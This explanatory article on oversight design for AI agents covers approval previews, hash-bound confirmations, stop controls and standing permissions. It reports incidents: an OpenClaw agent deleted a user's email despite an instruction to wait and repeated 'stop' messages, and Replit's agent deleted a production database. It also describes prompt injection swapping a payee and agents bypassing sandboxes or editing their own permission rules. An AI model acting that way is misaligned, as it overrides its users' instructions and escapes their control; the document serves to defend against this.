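Diffs get harder to use as they get longer. Few people will read a 2,000-line diff closely, and judging even a short one takes some programming knowledge.

### Why a command can hide its effects

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which AI agents had misused files or could have done so. Harm was confirmed in 158 of them, and the rest described attacks or weaknesses. Uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of the 290. In 80, the user had turned off approval requests or otherwise let the agent approve its own actions, so missing requests were a more common problem in these reports than uninformative ones. Uninformative requests also give people more reason to turn requests off. Because people mostly report unusual or serious failures, 31 in 290 doesn't measure how often a preview misleads an ordinary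 user.

A preview can show a complete command without showing what it will do. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever instructions `setup.py` contains, and the preview shows none of them. `cargo build` compiles a Rust program, but it also runs build scripts from any outside packages the program uses. If one of those packages is malicious, its script could read the user's private login key while the user sees only a routine build command. A single character can also change what a command affects. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but that character stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted that folder instead.

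Even when a command is shown in full, the user may not be able to tell what it will change. Zhong and colleagues propose letting the command run and showing the user what it did. Their file system, YoloFS, stores all the agent's changes separately and applies them to the original files only if the user accepts them. The preview then lists actual effects, such as a deleted log or a new line in a settings file. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could see this list noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, YoloFS still held the changes for the user to review, but the agent had mistaken them for part of the task, and a user could easily do the same.

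This approach works for file changes because the computer can discard them. It doesn't work for sending an email or reading a secret key, which can't be undone. YoloFS therefore requires permission before it allows access to sensitive files, and a gate for emails or payments still has to show its preview before the action happens.

### Building the preview from the real parameters

The model's request to send an email already contains the recipient, the text and the attachment, so the harness can copy these parameters directly into the preview. If the harness instead has the model describe the email, the description may not match the request, and the user may then approve something other than what the harness will execute.

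*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a confirmation card that the browser draws in its own part of the window, so the web page can't restyle it, add text to it or push part of it out of view. If a parameter contains formatting code, the card displays it as plain text. The card also shows where each parameter came from. If the user never mentioned the recipient of a transfer, the card labels the name as coming from the web page, which gives the user a reason to hesitate. "Deny" is the most prominent button. Cloudscape similarly advises against preselecting approval for risky operations, because someone could approve one by accidentally pressing Enter.

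Many people can't read raw parameters, so Cloudscape shows a short description first and puts the exact parameters in an expandable section. This works well for a tool that only reads data. For an email or payment, though, the destination and the data should be visible from the start, because a hurried user won't expand the section.

The method also works less well for clicks, because the harness receives only their coordinates. It has to read the button and the form's contents from the page, and if it misreads them, the preview will be wrong.

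### Executing exactly what the user approved

Even an accurate preview is useless if the agent then does something else, which can happen by accident. When the model writes the confirmation question as ordinary text, as Operator did, it may write the actual request to the tool only after the user has said yes.

Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to each of 227 questions from eight models. The models took the action after 117 of the 120 simple requests for permission. The other questions offered an alternative, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information, and the models took the action in only 33% to 75% of these cases, depending on the type of question. A confirmation request should therefore contain a single proposal that "yes" fully answers.

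The models' requests after the "yes" often differed from the intended ones in small ways. Of the 122 requests that a program could compare, only 56 matched in every parameter. Two reviewers checked 40 of the requests by hand and judged that all of them carried out the intended action, so most of the differences were probably in formatting. But a harness can't safely assume that a difference is harmless. It is simpler to have the model write the complete request before the confirmation question, then save and execute that version.

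*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version for irreversible actions. The system computes a hash of the item under review, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. When the person approves, the system stores the hash with the decision. The hash identifies what the person approved, unlike a log entry such as "Alice approved". Just before execution, a separate component computes the hash again and blocks the action if the two differ. If the reviewer edits the item, the record includes hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may go out.

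For the email to Anna, the hash should cover the contents of `guests-2025.xlsx`, not just its name. Otherwise the agent could rewrite the file after the user checked it, and the approval would still look valid.

The component that checks the hash must be the only one with the password or key for the action. Before agents, the person who approved a change to a program usually made it too, from their own account. An agent may have its own access, which lets it skip the check. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the agent can reach the user's credentials. They tested their design only on synthetic plans and by reconstructing 271,035 past decisions, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in a live product.

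A hash also can't prevent changes on someone else's website. If a restaurant raises its deposit after the user approves the payment, the agent's saved click is unchanged but now pays the higher amount. The harness would have to read the amount again, or the bank would have to check it.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

European banks already make this check for many online payments. As EBA, the European Banking Authority, summarizes the EU's payment directive, when a customer starts a remote electronic payment, the provider must use an authentication that links it to a specific amount and a specific payee. The name for this is dynamic linking. The details are in Article 5 of a 2018 EU regulation, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. Strong customer authentication means proving the payer's identity in at least two independent ways,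 such as with a phone and a fingerprint. Article 5 has four main requirements:

- The provider makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The provider accepts the code only for the original amount and payee.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.

The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering throughout the process. So the rule covers both the preview and the execution.

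Suppose the restaurant asks for a deposit of €60. The bank's app shows "€60 to Trattoria Rossi", and the user approves it. If the site then adds a €6 booking fee, the code for €60 can't authorize a payment of €66, so the user has to approve the new amount. The user would also have to approve the payment again if a prompt injection led the agent to replace the payee. The bank makes this check outside the agent, so it works even if the model is completely wrong.

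Dynamic linking protects only the amount and the payee. If the agent orders the wrong pizza from the right restaurant at the same price, or gives the wrong delivery address, the code is still valid. A preview for a food order therefore needs to show the items and the address too, and the harness should require a new approval if any of these details change.

The regulation's wording may change. In April 2026 the EU's Council published the final compromise texts of a new package of payment laws, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026).

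### Several actions in one request

Batching confirmations saves the user from answering the same question repeatedly, but it makes a bad item easier to miss. OpenAI advises combining only imminent, well-defined actions, which at least ensures that the details exist when the user decides. For five invitations with the same text, a single preview can show the text once and list the five addresses. If the texts differ, the user needs to see each one. When a request involves several tools, Cloudscape's design shows them one at a time and lets the user allow or skip each. This is slower than an "Approve all" button, but the user can reject one item without losing the rest.

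Payment law has faced the same problem, because a company may pay hundreds of suppliers at once. EBA's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* addresses whether the payer must be made aware of every payee. It says the payer must be able to check the full list if they wish, and the provider must link the authentication code to every payee on it. This prevents anyone from adding a supplier afterward, even if the payer didn't read the list.

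The regulation requires the code to be specific to the batch's total amount, not to each individual amount. Under that provision alone, someone could swap the amounts for two suppliers without invalidating the code, although the separate duty to protect payment details from tampering should prevent this. A gate for an agent's batch can avoid the gap by tying the approval to each complete item, such as a payee with its amount or an email with its recipient, text and attachment.

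## Stopping, pausing and taking over

Suppose a user approves a batch of invitations and notices, as the first one goes out, that they all give the wrong day. The gate can't stop the rest because the user has already approved them, so the user needs a stop control.

A stop control also lets people interrupt actions that never reach a confirmation gate. A gate holds only actions that the model or the harness flags as risky, and some problems involve no single risky action. An agent that reloads the same page 400 times, or reads through a folder of medical letters to find a phone number, might never trigger a confirmation request, though anyone watching would want to stop it. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and by then the agent may have done part of the damage.

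A stop ends the run and discards the agent's plan. A pause keeps the plan so that the agent can continue later. If the user takes over, they operate the agent's browser or desktop themselves. Undo reverses actions the agent has already taken, which stopping and pausing don't do.

OpenAI points out that continuing a conversation with the model after a pause doesn't restore the browser session, the login or the variables of a running script, so the harness has to preserve them. Even then, if the agent is booking a restaurant table, the site may log the user out or give the table to someone else.

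Taking over requires that the user and the agent never control the mouse at the same time. OpenAI tells users of its practice desktop to let the running command finish before they type. One of its sample programs also releases the mouse button and any held keys if an action fails partway, so that a user who takes over doesn't find a key such as Shift still held down. When the user hands control back, the agent's last screenshot is out of date, so the harness should send a new one before the model proposes anything.

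### What a stop has to reach

When the user presses stop, the model may still be writing its next request. The harness can cancel the generation, and OpenAI tells developers never to execute a partially generated action. For example, if `rm -rf photos/duplicates` were cut off after `photos`, running it would delete the whole collection instead of just the duplicates.

Requests that the model has finished writing but the harness hasn't executed are the easiest to stop, because the harness only has to discard them.

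A running script is harder to stop, especially if it contains many actions. OpenAI's sample program stops waiting for a script after 30 seconds, but the script can keep clicking on the machine where it runs. A stop button has to end the script on that machine. If it only closed the connection, the user would see "Stopped" while the script kept sending emails.

A script can also start work that continues after the script ends, such as a background process on the same computer or a job on someone else's server. If the agent has told a mailing service to send 2,000 newsletters over the next hour, stopping the agent does not stop the emails. The harness has to send the service a separate cancellation request, if the service accepts one.

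Many agents delegate work to helper agents. Stopping the main agent can leave its helpers running unless the harness records which ones it started. Claude Code, for example, delegates work this way and has a `/tasks` command for keeping track of a session's parallel work.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, handles most of these cases. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from February 2026, describes a `/stop` command that ends the current run, clears queued follow-ups, stops the helpers and reports how many it stopped. To stop a background process, the user has to separately ask the agent to kill it, according to OpenClaw's *FAQ* as of October 2026. This is a weak arrangement because part of the stop depends on the model the user is trying to stop.

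### Pressing stop during the second of five actions

Suppose the user has approved five actions in one request, and the harness carries them out in order. The reservation takes 1.5 seconds. At 1.8 seconds the harness passes the email for Anna to the mail server, and at 2.0 seconds the user presses stop.

| Action | State at 2.0 seconds | Result | Can the user reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the table | Finished | The booking stands | Yes, free until Thursday noon |
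| 2. Email Anna | Already with the mail server | Anna gets the email | No, only send a correction |
| 3. Email Ben | Waiting | Nothing goes out | Nothing to reverse |
| 4. Email Clara | Waiting | Nothing goes out | Nothing to reverse |
| 5. Add the dinner to a shared calendar | Waiting | No entry appears | Nothing to reverse |

The harness could still have stopped Anna's email at 1.7 seconds, but not at 2.0, however well the developer built the stop button. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the documentation of a smaller agent product, lists network requests already in progress among the limits of the product's emergency stop. Some mail services hold outgoing mail for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. A harness could do the same for every email an agent sends, which would have almost no drawbacks and make the stop button much more useful.

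The outcome of the second action can also be unclear if the harness drops the connection before the mail server replies. Anna may get two invitations if the agent tries again, or none if it treats the email as sent. The harness should check the "Sent" folder before the agent retries or moves on.

If all five actions are in one script, the harness has no waiting requests to discard, so actions 3 to 5 will go ahead unless the harness ends the script. Ending it abruptly can separate steps that belong together. For example, an agent that moves appointments to a new calendar by deleting each one and then recreating it could stop between the two steps and lose an appointment. It's safer to finish such a pair before stopping.

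### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email and continued after she sent it messages telling it to stop. Willison (2026), a programmer's weblog, reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots.

Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting anyway. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw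 wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the instruction to ask first had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. Yue said her instruction got lost in that step. Her confirmation gate had consisted of that one sentence in the conversation, so losing it removed the gate.

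Tom's Hardware reports that the agent later promised to save the rule in a memory file that survives compaction. This makes the agent less likely to lose the rule, but the protection still depends on the model following it. A gate in the harness that held every deletion for confirmation would have worked even after the model lost the instruction.

OpenClaw had a stop control at the time. Its code compared each incoming message with six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". A message consisting of only one of these words ended the run without involving the model. None of Yue's messages matched because they all contained additional text. PC Gamer also noticed that she had never sent "stop" by itself. In the release notes for version 2026.2.24-beta.1, OpenClaw (2026) announced a longer list of phrases, and the list now includes all three of Yue's commands word for word.

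The accounts differ on how much email she lost. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* says it deleted hundreds of messages, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. One command in the screenshots was meant to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. The agent therefore probably didn't delete the entire inbox, and she may have been able to restore some of the mail from the trash.

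All these reports rely on Yue's own posts, and PC Gamer said the story might not be real. But the old code confirms that her messages in the screenshots would not have stopped the agent.

### Why a typed "stop" is weaker than a button

An ordinary chat message may reach the model too late to stop an action. As of October 2026, OpenClaw by default passes a message sent during a run to the model at "the next model boundary", after the current step. If that step is a command that deletes thousands of emails in a loop, the message may arrive after the emails are gone. The model then has to interpret the message. "Do not do that" could refer to the last deletion, to deleting in general or to the whole task, and a model that has lost the original instruction will have difficulty telling which.

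A stop control in the harness can act in the middle of a step, and it ends the run however the model interprets the request. A typed command can do the same if the harness intercepts it. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* describes how the harness handles messages that contain only a slash command, and OpenClaw's list of stop phrases works similarly.

With a list of stop phrases, users have to type one exactly, and few will remember which ones work while an agent is deleting their email. A looser rule would cause false alarms, since "add a stop in Lyon" would end the planning of a train trip. OpenClaw kept exact matching and made the list longer, including versions in several other languages. By October the list in its FAQ had gained "halt" and lost "wait", perhaps because people also type "wait" when they only want to add something.

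A visible button is easier, provided it is in the interface the user has open. OpenClaw's web interface already had a Stop button in February, but Yue was using a chat app on her phone. If an agent can take instructions from a phone, the user should be able to stop it there with one tap.

### Controls that don't wait for the user

In January 2025, OpenAI described a feature of Operator called watch mode. On certain sites, such as email services, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after coming back. OpenAI found that after adding its defenses, only one of the 31 prompt injection scenarios in its test was still truly concerning. Watch mode and a separate monitor both covered that scenario.

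Watch mode can detect whether someone is there, but not whether they are paying attention. A user who moves the mouse now and then while talking on the phone would probably count as present. Watch mode also removes much of the reason for using an agent, since the user has to watch it work. That's reasonable for a few minutes in an email account, but not for an hour of comparing hotels.

OpenAI recommends that developers limit the number of steps, the time or the cost of a run. Such limits work even when the user is asleep. OpenAI's sample program allows 20 responses from the model, and if the twentieth still requests an action, the program reports an error instead of executing it. This stops an agent stuck in a loop but doesn't limit the damage much, because a single response can contain a script that deletes 10,000 emails. To limit the damage, the harness would have to count the actions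 themselves. A limit of 20 deletions per run might have saved most of Yue's email, even though the agent had lost her instruction and ignored her messages.

PyAutoGUI, a library that lets a script move the mouse and type, has a fail-safe for a user who is present but has no time to look for a button. If the user pushes the mouse pointer into a corner of the screen, the library raises an error that normally ends the script. OpenAI tells developers to leave this on. The library checks the pointer only when the script calls one of its functions, so a script that is deleting files by other means will continue. A script written to ignore errors may also continue. If the agent works on a remote desktop, moving the mouse on the user's own computer won't trigger the fail-safe unless the two are connected.

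Users sometimes leave a confirmation request unanswered. OpenAI's sample program, which asks before running a script, treats every answer except "yes" as a refusal, even an empty line. This is the right default, because the opposite rule would let an agent spend money while its user was away. But the program then tells the model that the user declined, which isn't quite true when the answer was blank. A model told that the user declined may drop the task or try another method when it should leave the question open. A harness should therefore record a missing answer separately from a refusal.

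### The report and the activity log

After a stop, the user needs to know what the agent has already done. For the five actions above, a useful report would be:

- Done: table for six reserved on Friday, December 11, at 8 p.m. You can cancel free of charge until Thursday noon.
- Sent, but not confirmed: the email to Anna.
- Not started: the emails to Ben and Clara, and the calendar entry.
- Still running: nothing.

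The harness should write this report from its own records, because a model can write a fluent account of what it did and still leave out an email it sent. OpenAI advises developers to check the outcome of a run and not to rely only on the model's final answer. This advice applies even more to a run that ended halfway. The model also needs this report before it continues.

Current products provide these records in different forms. As of December 2025, Chrome shows a log of steps while the agent works, so a user who sees a mistake can stop the agent at once. OpenClaw saves full transcripts as files, which are more complete than Chrome's log but of little help to someone in a hurry. Its reply to `/stop` gives the number of helpers it stopped, but not what they had finished.

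How far a log can be trusted also depends on where it is stored. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. O'Reilly warned that an intruder who got in could filter out messages and change the agent's responses before the owner saw them. Developers should therefore keep the log somewhere that neither the agent nor its chat interface can edit.

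### Runs that nobody is watching

Stop buttons and live logs don't help a user who is asleep, and overnight work is one of the main attractions of agents. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman in a February 2026 interview that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If errors are independent, such a system completes all 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time. The best agents have improved since then, but small errors can still compound over a long run.

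Some users responded by constantly checking on their agents, even during parties, according to Goldman. It is less tiring to choose carefully which tasks an agent does unattended. Bret Greenstein, an executive at the consulting firm West Monroe, was willing to let an agent scan LinkedIn messages or follow the news overnight, but not answer customers. The harness can enforce a similar division by letting the agent read, search and draft at night while holding every request for approval until morning. The drawback is that urgent actions that need approval will not happen in time.

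Stopping one run of a scheduled task doesn't necessarily cancel later runs. In February 2026 Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Claude Cowork, its agent for general work. Willison (2026) noted that these ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. If the computer was asleep at the scheduled time, Cowork ran the missed task automatically once the computer woke up, so someone who shut a laptop to prevent a task would only have postponed it. A stop control for scheduled work should let the user choose whether to end the current run or cancel the whole schedule.

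### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to build them so that the people overseeing them can intervene in their operation or interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The requirement applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so the control can differ between systems.

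The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the delay did not change what the human-oversight duties require.

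An agent that tidies a private inbox or books a restaurant would normally fall outside these rules, so Article 14 wouldn't have helped Yue even if it had been in force. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, and stopping it in a "safe state" requires more than a quick halt. If an employer stops it after it has sent 40 of 100 rejection letters, someone has to be able to find out which 40 applicants received one.

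## Standing permissions by site, command, plan and category

A user who books a table at the same restaurant every Friday has to approve nearly the same request 52 times a year. A standing permission would remove most of those questions. It would also remove the preview, so if the agent picks the wrong date one week, nobody sees the mistake before the booking goes through. How much protection the user gives up depends on how far the permission reaches:

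| Dimension | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The user, for their own agent | An employer, for everyone's agents |
| Destination | One restaurant's site | Any site |
| Kind of action | Reserve a table | Anything the agent can do |
| Data | Name and mobile number | All the user's files |
| Duration | This booking | No end date |
| Revocation | One click in a list | Only by uninstalling the agent |

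Any limit the user leaves out makes the permission broader. "Book at Trattoria Rossi without asking" restricts the destination and the kind of action, but it still covers a table for 40, a €500 deposit and a booking three years from now.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that their permission decisions depended on scope, risk, the task and the environment. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a user study, found that people's choices about sharing data varied strongly with the context of the communication. Someone may gladly give a restaurant their phone number but refuse to give it to a survey site, and a rule such as "the agent may share my phone number" would allow both.

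A standing permission is also different from an instruction. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop can accept the order because weeks earlier the user authorized the agent to use their account, and the shop never sees the new instruction. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends keeping what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for. An agent should take an action only if a permission covers it and the task calls for it.

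### Who can grant one

OpenAI accepts only the user's own typed instructions as permission. This rule matters even more for standing permissions, because the agent will skip every later confirmation that a false one covers. If an email contains the sentence "The user has approved all transfers to this account," the harness must not store it as a standing permission.

The agent also shouldn't be able to write its own permission rules. Permissions are usually stored in a settings file, and an agent that can run commands can often edit files. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) suggests testing this by trying to change the rules once with the person's credential and once with the agent's. Only the person's credential should work.

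Coding agents can also take permission rules from the project they are working on. A team might store a rule in a shared folder that allows its usual test command, so that members don't each have to write one. But anyone who supplies a project folder can then write rules for the recipient's agent. If a user downloads a stranger's project and marks its folder as trusted, the allow rules inside take effect, perhaps before the user has read them. It is safer for the agent to ignore project rules, but users who relied on them are then asked to approve each command until they write their own.

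Rules that only restrict the agent are much safer to accept than rules that grant it permissions, because wrongly granting a permission can expose someone's data, which is worse than the time lost to a mistaken block. In Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, a company's administrators can block sites even if individual users have permitted them.

Software can also guess what a user would allow. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* learned from people's earlier choices and was right in 94.4% of the cases where it was confident. Without any history for a user, its accuracy was 66.9%. Such a guess could be a good suggestion for a rule, but the user should still have to accept it.

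### The forms in use

Two product guides show most of the current forms of standing permission. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes the browser agent as of August 2026. *Safety and approvals*, from the French AI company Mistral, covers Work, the company's agent for office tasks.

| Form | What one approval covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Once | One action | "Allow this action" in Claude in Chrome |
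| Session | One function until the session ends | "Always allow" in Work |
| Site | Most actions on one website | "Always allow actions on this site" in Claude in Chrome |
| Command prefix | Every command with the same beginning | Rules in Codex |
| Approved plan | The sites and approach in the plan | Claude in Chrome's older side panel |
| Whole mode | Almost everything | "Skip all approvals" in Claude in Chrome |

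The labels are easy to confuse. When Mistral's Work asks about an action, "Always allow" lasts only for the session. In Claude in Chrome, it lasts until the user revokes it. Cloudscape, Amazon's design guide, uses "Allow for this chat" for the shorter permission and "Always allow" for one that applies in every conversation. This wording is clearer, and Mistral could adopt it without changing how Work behaves.

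### Claude in Chrome's modes and site grants

Claude in Chrome has three modes. In "Manually approve", the user decides on each action, though they can approve several at once. In "Automatically approve", Claude reviews its own actions for safety and asks only when needed. In "Skip all approvals", Claude neither asks nor runs this review. The automatic mode is the default in the newer side panel, which runs as a session of Claude Cowork, so new users there start with a standing permission that Anthropic chose.

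Manual mode differs between the two side panels. In the older one, Claude first writes a plan that lists the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude can work within it but asks again before departing from it or taking certain sensitive actions. In the newer panel, there is no plan. Claude asks before each action, and the user can deny it, allow it once, or allow everything on that website.

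The newer panel has a drawback here, because approval of a plan ends with its task and a site grant doesn't. A plan is harder to enforce, though. Software can check whether a website is on its list, but someone or something has to judge whether a click still fits the "approach".

The "Always allow actions on this site" permission lets Claude act repeatedly on a website without asking, except for a few protected actions such as downloading a file. Anthropic advises using it only on sites the user completely trusts and warns that Claude "may take unintended actions across the website".

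How dangerous a whole-mode permission is depends on which other protections remain. Among the harnesses tested in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, those with a most permissive mode also dropped the sandbox in that mode, the isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. Without a sandbox, a successful prompt injection can do anything the user's account can do. It seems clearly better to skip the approval questions but keep the sandbox and its firm refusals, although some tools that start their own sandbox would then need a second attempt with approval.

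### Approval in the first prompt

A user can also give permission in the request that starts the task. OpenAI lists the actions for which this can be enough:

- logging in to a site that the user asked the agent to visit
- accepting the browser's permission prompts
- passing an age check
- accepting a website's "are you sure?" warnings
- uploading files
- moving or renaming files
- entering code written by the model into tools or an operating system
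- sending sensitive data, if the user approved that specific use

The prompt has to be explicit. "Log in to my university's site and upload `essay.pdf` to the history course" covers the login and the upload, but if the prompt is "Sort out my essay", the agent has to ask just before each one. "Use my work address for this delivery" lets the agent give the shop that address but not the user's phone number.

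Sending messages, deleting data and confirming payments are not on the list. OpenAI wants the agent to ask right before it takes those actions, even if the user requested them at the start. The amount of harm alone doesn't explain the distinction, since uploading the wrong document can be as bad as emailing it. The reason may be that a user who names a file and a site has already decided what will go where, whereas the text of an email usually doesn't exist yet. But by that reasoning, a user who dictates an email word for word shouldn't need to approve it again.

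The item about "are you sure?" warnings is the hardest to apply because a website may use the same words before discarding a draft and before closing an account. The agent has to check what each warning is about, since permission to click through warnings doesn't include permission to delete data.

### A grid of four sites and five kinds of action

Suppose an agent can use a webmail account, a work chat, a file storage service and a project board. On each of them it can read, archive, send or share, delete, and change settings, which makes 20 combinations. In the grid below, S marks the combinations that a site grant for the webmail account allows, A marks those that a waiver for archiving allows, and N marks the one that a narrow grant for archiving in the webmail account allows.

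| | Read | Archive | Send | Delete | Change settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webmail | S | S, A, N | S | S | S |
| Work chat | | A | | | |
| File storage | | A | | | |
| Project board | | A | | | |

Without further protections, the site grant opens five cells, including the three dangerous ones. Changing settings may be the worst of these, because a new forwarding rule could send all the user's future incoming email to a stranger. The narrow grant opens one cell, and the waiver for archiving opens four, though the user can usually restore whatever the agent archives.

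A waiver for deleting would open four cells, just as the one for archiving does, but it would be much more dangerous. If the agent gains access to a fifth site, a category-level waiver automatically extends to it, while a site grant expands when the site adds a feature, such as payments in a chat app.

A narrow grant can remove nearly as many confirmation questions as a broad one. If tidying an inbox takes 200 archiving actions, five emails and two deletions, a grant for the whole site removes all 207 questions, while a grant for archiving alone removes 200. The user still has to answer the seven questions about emails and deletions, which are the ones worth reading.

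### Sites or categories

Category-level waivers let users set permissions according to how much harm an action can do. Archiving is about equally harmless in an inbox and on a project board, while archiving and deleting have very different consequences within the same inbox. With one rule for archiving, a user can waive confirmation in both places and still be asked before anything is deleted, which no combination of site grants allows.

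Site grants are easier to enforce because comparing addresses takes no interpretation. Chrome does this with its list of sensitive sites. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about folders. Software can unambiguously check a rule that allows reading files in `/project`, but a model deciding whether reading another file is relevant to the task can get it wrong, and an attacker can try to mislead it. A site grant also covers only that site, so it doesn't apply when the agent follows a link from an email to an unknown page.

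Enforcing a permission by category requires deciding which actions belong to that category. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort tools into categories such as deleting or sending, based on each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and then simulated rules that forbade a category. The system failed to block 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the 14% only to 11%, because the model had labelled most of the missed tools confidently.

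Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate for ordinary ones is probably lower, but none of the descriptions were intentionally misleading. A malicious tool could describe deletion as archiving. Deception is even easier on a web page, where a button marked "Archive" does whatever the site's owner programmed it to do. A user who waives confirmation for archiving on every site is therefore trusting labels on sites they have never visited.

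But a trusted site can contain untrusted text. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, as of November 2026, advises people to avoid sites with content from unknown users, and almost every inbox contains some. If the user has allowed the agent to take any action on the webmail site, it can already forward messages from there, so an attacker's email doesn't have to lure it to another site.

Limiting a permission by both site and kind of action avoids most of these problems. Mistral's Work comes close to this for the services a user connects to it. For example, Linear, a project tracker, appears in Work as dozens of separate functions, such as "List Comments", "Save Comment" and "Delete Customer". Each has its own switch in the settings, and turning one on allows roughly one kind of action on one service. Because each function is named, the harness doesn't have to work out what a click would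 do. Mistral suggests pre-authorizing functions that only read, and keeping manual approval for those that change or send something until the user trusts them.

Few people will go through dozens of switches for every service, so sensible defaults matter more than the number of options. Some functions are also broad, such as "Save Issue", which may change any issue on the board, including a colleague's. And an agent that works by clicking has no named functions to switch on or off.

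### What people did with category rules

Yan also tested whether people without a professional software background could use category rules. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions, such as reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually. A second group saw only the actions that a model passed on to them. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

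The 35 people in the third group set 140 rules. They chose "ask" 114 times, "never" 16 times and "allow" 10 times, so under most of the rules the agent still had to ask each time. The number of requests fell from 18 to an average of 10.9 per person, mostly because five of the 18 actions belonged to none of the four categories and ran automatically. The third group spent 129 seconds on its decisions, including the time needed to set the rules, and the first group spent 142, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

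The rules didn't improve protection either. The third group stopped about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that approved everything individually. Only 15 of the 148 such actions that went through in the third group ran under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked. Yan also recruited some members of this group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison between groups somewhat less reliable.

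This is weak evidence against category-level waivers in general, because a mistake in any of the four categories can be serious, and "ask" is a sensible answer to "May the agent spend money?" Yan didn't offer a rule for something like archiving, where more people might have chosen "allow".

### The "python" rule

Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox. The user has to approve any command that needs to leave it, unless a rule already allows every command with the same beginning. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed all commands that begin with "python", but gives no exact figure.

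Such a rule looks like permission to use one program. But Python is a programming language, and the `python` command runs whatever code it receives:

```
python -m pytest
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('photos')"
```

The first command runs a project's tests, and the second deletes the folder `photos` and everything in it. The rule allows both. The agent can also write any code to a file and run it with `python task.py`. Python code can read private files, contact servers and start other programs, including ones the user never allowed. Outside the sandbox, the rule therefore permits almost anything the user's own account can do.

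One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`. This command starts another copy of Codex without approval requests or a sandbox, so a rule for a single command in effect permitted everything that copy did.

These users worked at an AI company, so lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the main explanation. Trębacz and colleagues put more weight on frustration. The default mode stopped even for simple Python scripts and routine network requests. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user. Repeated interruptions make it tempting to add a one-word rule that prevents most of them.

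A rule for the whole command, `python -m pytest`, would be much narrower, but the agent could still run other code by editing the tests first. Tying the permission to a hash of the test files would prevent this, but a coding agent changes tests so often that the user would soon be answering permission requests again. It's more practical to let the tests run inside the sandbox, where they need no permission. Prefix rules are better suited to programs that can do little harm whatever text follows, such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder.

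### Making a waiver deliberate

People often create a standing permission when asked about a single action. "Always allow" appears beside "Allow" and takes little more effort to choose. Wang and colleagues warn that such choices silently widen what the agent can do, and that permissions tend to grow without ever shrinking. They connect this to a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. An overly broad configuration had given the agent write access to live data during a development task.

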